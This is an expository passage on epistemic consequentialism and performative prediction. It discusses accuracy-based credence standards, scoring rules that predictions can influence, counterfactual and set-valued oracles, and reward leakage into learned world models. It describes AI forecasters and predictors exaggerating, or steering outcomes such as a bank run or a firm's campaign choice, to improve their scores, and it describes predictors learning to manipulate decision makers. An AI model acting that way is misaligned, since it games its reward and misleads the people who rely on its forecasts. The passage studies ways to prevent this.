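James Joyce also separates the choice of a belief from the belief chosen. He compares incoherent credences like Caie's to the effects of a pill that makes people choose irrationally. If someone rewards people for taking the pill, taking it can be rational even though the choices they make afterward are not. Carr replies that the handstand case can't be split into a rational choice and an irrational belief. Once you are certain of success, nothing is wrong with being certain. The only possible complaint is that you ignored Bayes' rule to get there,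 and by the act standard you should have ignored it.

In later work, Joyce proposes that rational credences must be ratifiable, meaning that if you suppose you will adopt a credence, you don't expect any other to be more accurate. Accepting the bribe fails this test, because even if Emily supposes that she will deny the child is there, she expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate. In Promotion only 0.5 passes, and in Leap every credence does, so the results match the state standard's.

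Joyce gives a different reason for these restrictions. According to Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Joyce applies consequentialism only to agents who are "committed to using the credences they choose" for tasks such as estimating or pricing bets. If Emily took the bribe, she would still want to steer her mower around the child, so she would not be using her credence of 0 for such tasks. This explains the restrictions better than direction of fit alone, because it connects them to what beliefs are for.

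However, the test may be too strict. People are sometimes unsure what their own credences are. On the supposition that they have a particular credence, being certain that they have it would always make them more accurate. Their actual credences therefore fail the test, even though some uncertainty about one's own mind seems reasonable.

Sylvan also doubts that a theory is still consequentialist if it uses a further norm to decide which consequences count. Konek and Levinstein say theirs is, because accuracy alone determines which states are better. Whether the theory is called consequentialist matters less than Carr's question about what justifies ignoring some of a belief's effects. If the value of accuracy doesn't, something else must, and Joyce's appeal to use is one candidate.

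### Does rationality require a proper measure?

In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) attack an assumption behind most of this debate. They call an agent immodest if it doesn't expect any other credences to be more accurate than its own. David Lewis argued for immodesty on the grounds that if you trust a method that recommends a competing method, you should follow the recommendation and switch. Propriety is the stronger requirement that a measure of accuracy make every coherent agent immodest.

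Lewis's argument doesn't establish propriety. Someone who measures accuracy by absolute error and has a credence of 0.7 in rain is modest, since they expect certainty to do better. They can become immodest by moving to a credence of 1 or by changing what they value. Joyce's claim that any coherent credences could be the only rational response to some evidence would complete the argument, but Blackwell and Drucker offer as counterexamples two coherent states that no evidence would make rational: being certain that the chance of rain is 1 while having a credence of 0 in rain, and being certain both that it is raining and that one's own credence in rain is very low.

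They also argue that propriety prevents agents from correcting their mistakes. Suppose the delivery planner sees a red traffic light on its map. Bayes' rule would lower its credence in clear roads from 0.6 to 0.25, but a glitch leaves it at 0.6. When the planner discovers the glitch, it should surely be able to move to 0.25. But under its present credence, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for staying and about 0.36 for moving.

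One reply is that the discovery is new evidence, so the planner can apply Bayes' rule to it. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if the planner already had suitable credences about what would be true if it made such a mistake. An agent may not have considered every way it could go wrong. A defender of the state standard can instead extend Deference to Chance and let the planner judge its credence by what it knows the evidence supports. The evaluation is then again based on the evidence rather than the planner's current credence.

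A firm that builds a predictor can choose a proper measure without having to show that rationality requires one. The glitch is a more practical concern because it doesn't show up in the planner's own expected score, so correcting it requires actual outcomes or a check on how the planner updated.

Blackwell and Drucker would also treat epistemic bribes differently. A murderer can follow decision theory perfectly, and condemning what he does is the job of ethics. Similarly, the scientist who needs a grant may get more of the accuracy she wants by believing in God, but epistemic norms can still forbid the belief. This view keeps the norm against bribes without deriving it from the pursuit of accuracy.

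### Counterfactualism

In *You should believe and desire what would be best*, Roth (2026) rejects the distinction between what you should believe and what you should choose to believe. He defends counterfactualism, the view that you should believe whatever it would be best for you to believe. He argues that this gives stable advice, meaning that if you should believe something, you should still believe it once you do.

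In one of Roth's examples, you are investigating a murder that your friend Artie committed, and all the evidence points to him. You don't believe he did it, and you know that you don't. You therefore have excellent evidence for the claim "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it". Under a rule to believe whatever your present evidence supports, you should believe this claim, but believing it would make it false. Roth thinks views like Konek and Levinstein's have the same consequence.

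The objection works against a version that holds the world fixed as it was before you formed the belief. The formula above evaluates each state in a world where you are in that state. If you believed the combined claim, you would believe that Artie is the murderer, so the claim's second half would be false and a lower credence would fit better. You pass the test if you believe that Artie did it and reject the combined claim.

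Roth rules out bribes by adding that beliefs don't become better by causing other good beliefs. Emily would then get no credit for the way her denial improves her accuracy about the other ten children. But a belief can still get credit for making itself true. Roth says that in a version of Leap, believing you will succeed and believing you will fail are equally permissible. If "best" means "most accurate", his view favors credences of 0 and 1 over anything in between, as the act standard does. A forecaster judged this way would be free to push events toward its own forecasts.

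Roth also argues that Konek and Levinstein must accept bribes for desires. Suppose that if you want a box of mud, someone will arrange other boxes so that you form good desires about them. Wanting the mud seems as unreasonable as believing an obvious falsehood. But acquiring a desire is also different from having one, so a defender could apply the same distinction and judge the desire by whether its object is worth wanting.

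### What a designer can take from the distinction

For a designer, the distinction identifies exactly which effects an accuracy objective must ignore. When the chance of an event is *f*(*x*), the expected Brier penalty for a credence of *x* changes with *x* at the rate

$$2\,(x-f(x)) \;+\; f'(x)\,(1-2x)$$

The first term moves the credence toward the chance and is zero when they are equal. The second term comes from the credence's effect on the chance. Training that follows the state standard keeps the first term and drops the second.

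Suppose the firm sends out more vans when the delivery planner is more confident that the roads are clear, so that at credence *x* the chance of clear roads is 0.9 − 0.5*x*. A credence of 0.6 produces a chance of 0.6, so it meets the state standard. At that point, the first term is zero but the second is 0.1, so the planner can reduce its penalty by lowering its credence. The penalty is lowest at 0.575, where the chance of clear roads is about 0.61. The planner would understate the chance because doing so makes traffic slightly more predictable. Researchers who study performative prediction call 0.575 the optimal forecast and 0.6 the stable one. If a credence also affects other events that the planner forecasts, the designer must drop the terms for those effects too, because those terms make Emily's bribe attractive.

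The model should still include these effects after the terms are dropped. Konek and Levinstein say that an agent must take account of how its credences influence the world when it estimates what is true. The planner must account for the vans that its forecasts put on the road, or it will be wrong about the traffic. But rationality doesn't require it to use that influence to improve its score.

When every credence is a fixed point, as in Leap, the state standard doesn't determine which one the agent should hold. The designer needs another way to select one, and a process that selects for results could let the agent's goals influence its beliefs again.

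The standard also doesn't give an agent a reason to follow it. By Konek and Levinstein's account, if Emily wants only accuracy, she should prefer the act of taking the bribe, and learning that this would make her epistemically irrational needn't change what she wants. A developer who wants a predictor to ignore the second term has to build that into how they score and select the predictor, as consequence-invariant training is meant to do.

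## Predictions that change what they predict

The proofs that a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Many forecasts break this assumption because people act on them. If a navigation app names the fastest route home from a concert, enough drivers may take that route to jam it. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave such predictions their current name and a mathematical framework. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. There it refers to statements such as "I promise", which perform an act rather than describe one.

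### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of a predictive model and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people use it. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss on a piece of data *z*, its performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it helps to bring about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about:

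$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Optimality corresponds to the act standard for beliefs, and stability to the state standard. If the model only reports a probability *p* for a yes-or-no event, the true probability after the report is some function *f*(*p*). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the report is stable exactly when *p* = *f*(*p*), that is, when *p* is a fixed point of *f*. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a report at a fixed point matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have read it.

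Suppose a newspaper forecasts whether a new restaurant will survive its first year. An optimistic forecast attracts diners and lenders, so if the newspaper reports a survival probability of *p*, the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The forecast is accurate only at the fixed point, *p* = 0.6.

| Report | True probability | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
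| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | **0.20** |

The expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, which falls as the report rises, so the forecaster does best by claiming that the restaurant is certain to survive. This overstates the true probability by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty. But the restaurant's fate is also easier to predict when its probability of survival is 0.8 rather than 0.6, which lowers the penalty by 0.08.

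With weaker influence, the best report is closer to the truth. If a report of *p* makes the probability 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the forecaster scores best by reporting about 0.633, which makes the true probability about 0.607. This improves the expected score by less than 0.001 over reporting 0.6. A human forecaster would have little reason to pursue so small a gain, but a training process that keeps whatever scores higher could still find it.

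Perdomo and colleagues give a general formula for cases like these, using a biased coin. If a report of 0.5 makes the probability 0.5 + μ, and raising the report by one point raises the probability by ε points, the two solutions are

$$p_{stable} = 0.5 + \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad p_{optimal} = 0.5 + \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The weaker restaurant example has μ = 0.08 and ε = 0.2. Whenever ε is positive, the optimal report is further from 0.5 than the stable one, and it moves rapidly toward certainty as ε approaches one half.

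### How far the best report strays from the truth

At a fixed point between 0 and 1, changing the report affects the expected Brier penalty only by changing the event's true probability, and the penalty changes at the rate *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*). The fixed point can be optimal only if this rate is zero, which requires that *p* is exactly 0.5 or that the forecast has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule and any number of outcomes. If the response *f* is drawn at random from a broad enough family of smooth functions, there is zero probability that some report between the extremes is both optimal and a fixed point.

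They also limit how wrong the optimal report can be. For a yes-or-no question, the limit uses the convex curve *G* that defines the scoring rule:

$$|p-f(p)| \;\le\; \frac{|f'(p)|\cdot|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

Here *f*′(*p*) is the forecaster's influence, meaning how much the true probability moves when the report moves. The slope *G*′(*p*) is the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" at that report, so it measures how much the forecaster's score depends on the outcome. The curvature *G*″(*p*) measures how much a small misreport lowers the expected score. Errors are therefore large when the forecaster has a lot of influence, its score depends heavily on the outcome, and a small misreport lowers its expected score only slightly. The error is at most half the influence under the Brier rule and about 0.22 times the influence under the logarithmic rule.

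According to the formula, we can reduce the error by choosing a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. An exponential curve does this everywhere. If *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), its slope divided by its bend is always 1/*K*, so a large enough *K* makes the error as small as we like. The rule is still strictly proper, but the penalties for misreporting become extremely uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when the influence is 0.5, *K* has to be 50, and then the same small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way may predict badly wherever the penalties are small, and that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule that achieves small errors has such uneven penalties.

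With three or more outcomes, even this repair is impossible. For any amount of influence, there is some error that no proper rule can prevent, and when the influence is small, that error grows at least in proportion to it. The proof uses curves of reports that would all earn the same score if they were honest, which exist with three outcomes but not with two. A forecaster can move its report along such a curve with almost no loss in score, and that change may make the world more predictable.

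To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses for questions with five outcomes and found the best report under the Brier rule in 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the reports were off by more than 0.138. Real readers don't respond at random, so these figures are a poor guide to the error in any particular forecast, but they suggest that the problem is more than a curiosity.

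### How a score can favor a bank run

A forecast can also have several fixed points, and then honesty alone doesn't determine the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, so a report of *p* makes the probability

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.1, readers are calm and the bank is probably safe, while at 0.9 the forecast helps make the bank fail.

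| Report | True probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.054** |

Among the honest reports, the Brier rule penalizes 0.6 heavily and scores a probable run and a probable escape equally well. If the AI can report anything, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, because its score is best when the outcome is least in doubt, and the readers' reactions make a run slightly more predictable than calm.

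The exponential rule makes this worse in one respect. It keeps the report close to a fixed point, but because its curve rises from left to right, it always favors the fixed point with the highest probability of "yes". If "yes" means a run on the bank, the rule favors a run. A designer could make it favor survival by asking whether the bank will survive, but the predictor would then have a preference about what happens to the bank, which it was not supposed to have.

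### Forecasts conditional on the response

People change the outcome by responding to the forecast, so one remedy is to predict what would happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give a Covid-19 example. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 0.5, and distancing always prevents the cases. Then no single forecast can be right, because officials prevent the cases if the forecast is above 0.5, and the cases happen if it isn't. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

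A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome entirely through the response that the question specifies. Boeken and colleagues show that, if we know only which variables cause which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when this condition holds. The condition is easy to violate. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. The forecast for a restaurant can still influence which dish she orders there, and therefore how much she enjoys her lunch.

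Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose a firm will run whichever of two advertising campaigns is more likely to succeed. The true chances are 0.5 for campaign A and 0.25 for campaign B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the firm chooses A and the forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the firm chooses B, and the expected penalty is only about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie about A because the firm never runs that campaign. These numbers come from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who identified the problem in 2010.

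Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves this in general. For any nontrivial rule, someone could choose actions in a way that makes a false forecast score best, even for the action they take. For example, they might pick the predictable action only when the forecaster misreports it.

One of their two solutions suits a client who picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. The client pays the forecaster according to the utility that results, plus a small proper score. In the example, the firm could pay 1 for a successful campaign plus 0.2 × (1 − the Brier penalty). An honest forecaster then expects to earn 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while one that steers the firm to B expects only 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The added score must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between the actions, which is 0.25 here, so that it doesn't change which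 action the forecaster prefers. This resembles McCarthy's idea of selling the client's business to the weatherman. Both give the forecaster a stake in the outcome, here the campaign's success, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a disinterested predictor. The client must also be able to state its utilities, which Hudson considers often too difficult outside simple settings.

### Forecasters in competition

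Hudson's own remedy doesn't require stating utilities. At least two predictors give conditional forecasts, and each receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others. These differences add up to zero. If a predictor steers the client toward an easy question, it gains nothing, because the question is equally easy for its rivals.

In the campaign example, suppose two predictors both report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The firm uses what Hudson calls an optimistic rule, under which it believes the most favorable forecast it receives for each action. If one predictor switches to the true 0.5 for A, the firm runs A. That predictor expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 and its rival expects 0.34, so the honest one comes out 0.09 ahead. Either predictor therefore gains by abandoning the shared lie. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its report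 alone, the firm takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a random neural network set the true probabilities. The training let each predictor learn from its influence on the decision maker's choice. Without a safeguard, predictors became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they influenced it to take predictable actions. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the utility kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate.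 Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

The main theorem assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities. The experiment with slightly different predictions relaxes this assumption only a little, and it's unclear what happens when one predictor knows much more than the others. The incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes is also weak. A predictor that lies about them usually loses nothing, although a big enough lie gives its rivals a chance to exploit it.

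### Penalizing only the error

A forecaster that can influence the outcome cheats because it can reduce the part of its Brier penalty that comes from the outcome's unpredictability. A scorer could try to penalize it only for the other part, its error (*p* − *f*)².

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes doing this with audits. In his model, a forecaster is more likely to fail an audit the further its report is from the true probability, and it pays a fine if it fails. Adding a fine to a strictly proper rule only shrinks the distortion. In the weaker restaurant example, let the expected fine be *c* times the squared distance from 0.6. The best report is then

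$$0.6 + \frac{0.04}{2c+1.2}$$

This is 0.633 without a fine and 0.602 with *c* = 10, but no finite fine brings it to 0.6. Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a fixed salary, minus the fines. Only the audit then affects the forecaster's pay, so it reports honestly.

Chan acknowledges that the auditor must in effect know the true probability already, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. It is also debatable which probability the auditor should use. Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability before the forecast had any effect. In one of his models, a confident election forecast keeps the favorite's voters at home and moves the race toward 50–50. If a candidate starts with a 0.9 chance of winning, the audit rewards a report of 0.9, but that report reduces the chance to about 0.64.

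The other solution from Boeken and colleagues estimates the error from outcomes instead. Suppose a forecast of *p* applies to *n* independent cases, and the event happens in a share *s* of them. They charge the forecaster

$$(s-p)^2 - \frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}$$

The subtracted term removes the part of the squared gap that comes from chance, so the average penalty equals (*p* − *f*)². This works with as few as two cases. Suppose the newspaper's forecast applies to two restaurants. If it reports 1, each survives with probability 0.8. The penalty is 1 if both fail, which happens 4% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.04. If it reports 0.6, each survives with probability 0.6. The penalty is then 0.16, −0.24 or 0.36, depending on whether two, one or none survive, and the average is 0. The honest report now has the lower average penalty, even though the forecaster has as much influence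 as before.

The method needs at least two outcomes produced under the same forecast. Loan applicants can provide these, but a particular bank provides only one, because it either fails next month or doesn't. The method also doesn't penalize any of the three fixed points in the bank-run example, so it removes the forecaster's reward for choosing a run but gives it no reason to choose calm.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

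Armstrong's counterfactual oracle takes away the forecaster's influence in exactly those cases that count toward its score. An oracle here is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, have a random process hide a small fraction of the answers from everyone. When an answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

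$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where *I*ₑ is 1 if its answer *o* is hidden and 0 if not, and *S* scores the answer against the true value *F*. The oracle's best answer is therefore the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* represents the design as a pair of linked worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the unread world affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the other.

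Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions, but not on those that investors saw. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 if investors saw that prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling.

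Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question will read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it describes the wrong situation. The objection is serious when a founder wants to know whether her company will succeed, but much less so for warnings. Someone who asks about the risk of a flood wants to know what will happen if nobody prepares, and hopes people will act on the answer and make it false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point when it calls for self-negating prophecies about risks.

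The design also needs an automatic scorer that is hard to manipulate. Someone must test the medical treatment even when they haven't seen the forecast about it, or the oracle has no incentive to be accurate. Nobody may ask a second oracle a hidden question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the need for real hidden cases by placing them only in the world model the system uses for planning. The forecast is then only as accurate as that model's predictions about a world where nobody sees the forecast.

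### Training on past outcomes

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the outcomes that followed the last model's forecasts and then deploying it. When the model forecasts a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, each new report equals the true probability that the previous report produced. If the newspaper first reports 1 for the restaurant, its next reports are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, each half as far from the fixed point of 0.6 as the one before.

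The process converges here because the probability moves by less than the report does. In the Promotion case, the chance moves as far as the credence does, so retraining from 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and the data aren't too sensitive to the model. Convergence can fail if any of these conditions doesn't hold. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together.

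Retraining avoids the reward for influence because it treats past outcomes as fixed. Gradient descent can do the same if it holds outcomes constant when computing how the loss changes with the report, which drops the term for the report's effect on the outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets come close to fixed points if every trader is small, since a small trader can barely move the forecast and has little to gain from trying. Retraining works especially well with forecasts that are conditional on the response. Boeken and colleagues show that a single round then produces a correct, stable and optimal forecast, provided that every response keeps some chance of occurring and the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

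*Outside the Echo Chamber (2021)* argues against settling for stability, because stable models can have very high performative risk. It recommends that learners anticipate their effects and minimize that risk directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe the optimum as typically more desirable, but much harder to find and verify. A developer can check that a model is stable by looking at the data it produces. To check that it is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other model, each evaluated on the data that model would produce. Aiming for the optimum is reasonable for a bank that only wants to reduce its losses on loans. But for anyone who wants honest forecasts, lower risk is not a reason to prefer a model, because the newspaper also lowers its risk by claiming that the restaurant is certain to survive.

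Retraining doesn't guarantee that a predictor will ignore its influence. Hudson points out that a model might learn to search possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or that a model trained only on historical data might start using its influence once deployed. Choosing among finished models can also undo the benefit of retraining. If the newspaper tries several forecasters and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty, it will keep one that exaggerates.

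### Reporting a set of probabilities

When there are several fixed points, the starting position also determines which one retraining reaches. In the bank-run example, a model that starts below 0.6 ends up at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends up at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues count it as a safety advantage that no one has optimized this choice, but it still determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

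Heitzig argues that any rule an oracle uses to pick among self-fulfilling answers is a lever that it could learn to pull. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that answer true. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and that a fixed mathematical rule determine the set. If *f*(*C*′) is the chance of success after the oracle reports the set *C*′, the oracle must give the smallest set *C* for which

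$$C = \{\,f(C') : C' \subseteq C\,\}$$

The oracle starts this set with the chance of success if it gives no answer. It works out how people would react to that number, adds the resulting chance, and repeats this for every part of the growing set. Whichever part of the final set the founder believes, the resulting chance is still in the set. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains a single number.

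Under a mild assumption about how people react, the answer to a simple question is an interval between the chance without a forecast and the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. If the chance of a bank run is 0.3 without a forecast, the AI answers "between 0.1 and 0.3", and if that chance is 0.7, it answers "between 0.7 and 0.9". The AI has no choice to make in either case, but the first answer doesn't show that a run would become likely if readers expected one. Heitzig therefore offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling probability, which makes the interval wider and less informative.

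The rule removes the oracle's discretion only if the oracle's estimates of people's reactions are honest. An oracle that wanted a particular outcome could skew its estimate of how readers would respond to some answer and so shift the set. Scoring won't easily prevent this, because proper scoring rules are poorly suited to forecasts that are sets. The estimates have to come from a world model that some other method has kept honest.

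## How reward gets into a learned world model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to choose actions. The model predicts the result of each action, and usually the reward as well. The agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, can then improve through practice in the model instead of in the world. Researchers who build such agents have run into convenient beliefs as an engineering problem. Some methods deliberately make the model optimistic, and others train it only to make predictions that are useful for choosing actions. Even a model trained only for accuracy can mislead a policy, because optimizing the policy for predicted reward can favor actions whose reward the model overestimates.

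### Inferring the world from success

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains a common way to turn a decision into a question about probability. The method adds an imaginary signal of success to each step and sets the signal's probability to *e* to the power of the reward. A reward of 0 makes success certain, and a reward of −5 makes it very unlikely. The agent then assumes that every step succeeded and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it took. This works well if each action has only one possible result, because a plan then becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises.

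It goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of −3 or a gamble that gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is −4.5, so the sure −3 is better.

| Choice and outcome | Reward | Probability | Likelihood of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Gamble and lose | −5 | 0.9 | 0.0067 | 0.006 |
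| Take the sure reward | −3 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.050 |

The gamble leads to success with probability 0.106, and the sure reward leads to success with probability 0.050. An agent that began with no preference between them now picks the gamble 68% of the time. Winning accounts for 0.100 of the gamble's 0.106, so the agent's credence that the gamble wins, given that it leads to success, is about 94%.

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to a success signal it never observed. Among gamblers who got that signal, 94% won. The mistake is to use that figure for a gamble whose result is still open. The credence also fails the doubling test, because doubling all the rewards raises it from 94% to 99.96% while the true chance of winning stays at 10%.

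Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics (how the world responds to its actions), subject to a penalty that grows as the assumed dynamics depart from the true ones. In the example, increasing the chance of winning from 10% to 94% raises the expected reward from −4.5 to −0.29 and incurs a penalty of 1.96. The total is −2.24, which is better than −3.

The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed and let the inference change only the policy. If *V* is the value of the state that follows an action and *r* is the immediate reward, the two ways to rate the action are

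$$\text{Conditioned on success: } r+\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{V}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Dynamics held fixed: } r+\mathbb{E}\left[V\right]$$

The first formula lets one excellent outcome outweigh many terrible ones. The second uses the gamble's expected reward, which is −4.5. The agent still chooses partly at random in this framework, so it picks the gamble 18% of the time. Doubling the rewards lowers that rate to 5%. Without the repair, doubling them raises it from 68% to 98%.

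Levine calls the repair perhaps "a bit unsatisfying" because it gives up the simplicity of treating everything as one inference. But he then derives it as a standard approximation in which the agent may change its policy but not the dynamics. The state standard for beliefs similarly fixes the probabilities before comparing the options. However, the repair assumes that the agent already has the right dynamics. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system, so the agent must also learn the dynamics, and reward can affect how it learns them.

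### Training the model for what its predictions are worth

An agent usually learns a world model by predicting what happens next as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should consider how it will use the model when learning it. They call two models value equivalent if they give the same results when the agent computes a state's value from the reward and the value of the next state. These results must match for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states.

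Suppose a van arrives early, on time or late, and these outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 0 to the firm.

| | Early | On time | Late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both models are badly wrong about the van but give the right value. If each late arrival costs 4 and the firm also has to estimate the expected cost of lateness, the true figure is 1, but Model A gives 0 and Model B gives 2. Only the true probabilities give both quantities correctly. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until only the true one is left.

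They also prove that the model that best predicts the data can get values wrong even when another model of the same type would get them exactly right. For an agent that only needs to act well, this is a strong argument for value-equivalent models. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise counts their ability to ignore whatever the task doesn't involve as an advantage. As with other agents that have narrow goals, the drawback appears when someone uses the model to answer a different question. Value equivalence makes the model's probabilities depend on what the firm cares about, though it doesn't bias them toward good news, since Model A and Model B are both right about the van's worth.

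MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, learns a world model partly from reward. It turns its observations into an internal state and predicts how each action changes that state. Training adjusts the model so that its predicted rewards, values and choices of action match the rewards it received and the results of its own search, without requiring it to predict future observations.

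In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined the model MuZero learns. They trained 30 agents each on balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behavior, and were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. When they let the agents search without a learned preference for familiar actions, planning worked to some degree for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. With the preference, the search stayed close to the agent's usual behavior, where the model was more accurate.

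A particular flaw appears when the model is meant to represent chance. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's way of training then favors models with too little variation. Suppose clear roads are worth 10 to the planner and jams 0, and the roads are clear with probability 0.6. Training draws an outcome from the model, compares its value with the value of what actually happened, and squares the difference. If the model gives clear roads a probability of *q*, the average loss is

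$$100\,\left[\,0.4q+0.6(1-q)\,\right]=60-20q$$

This is lowest at *q* = 1. Apart from the factor of 100, it is the expected absolute error, which also rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. If the roads were clear with probability 0.4, training would drive *q* to 0, so the distortion is overconfidence rather than optimism. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values, which here is 100*q*(1 − *q*). The corrected loss is lowest at the true probability, *q* = 0.6. Most programs of this kind avoid the flaw because their models predict a single outcome for each action. MuZero's loss can also teach wrong values for individual states even when a model predicts the probabilities of outcomes perfectly, and Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately.

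### Models that are optimistic by design

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) goes further and trains the model and the policy on the same objective. It is motivated by the fact that a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. The more accurate model may make small mistakes in critical situations, while a worse one makes its mistakes in places the agent never visits. The best model under the shared objective gives each course of events a probability proportional to its true probability times its return (the total reward), so it differs from the true model.

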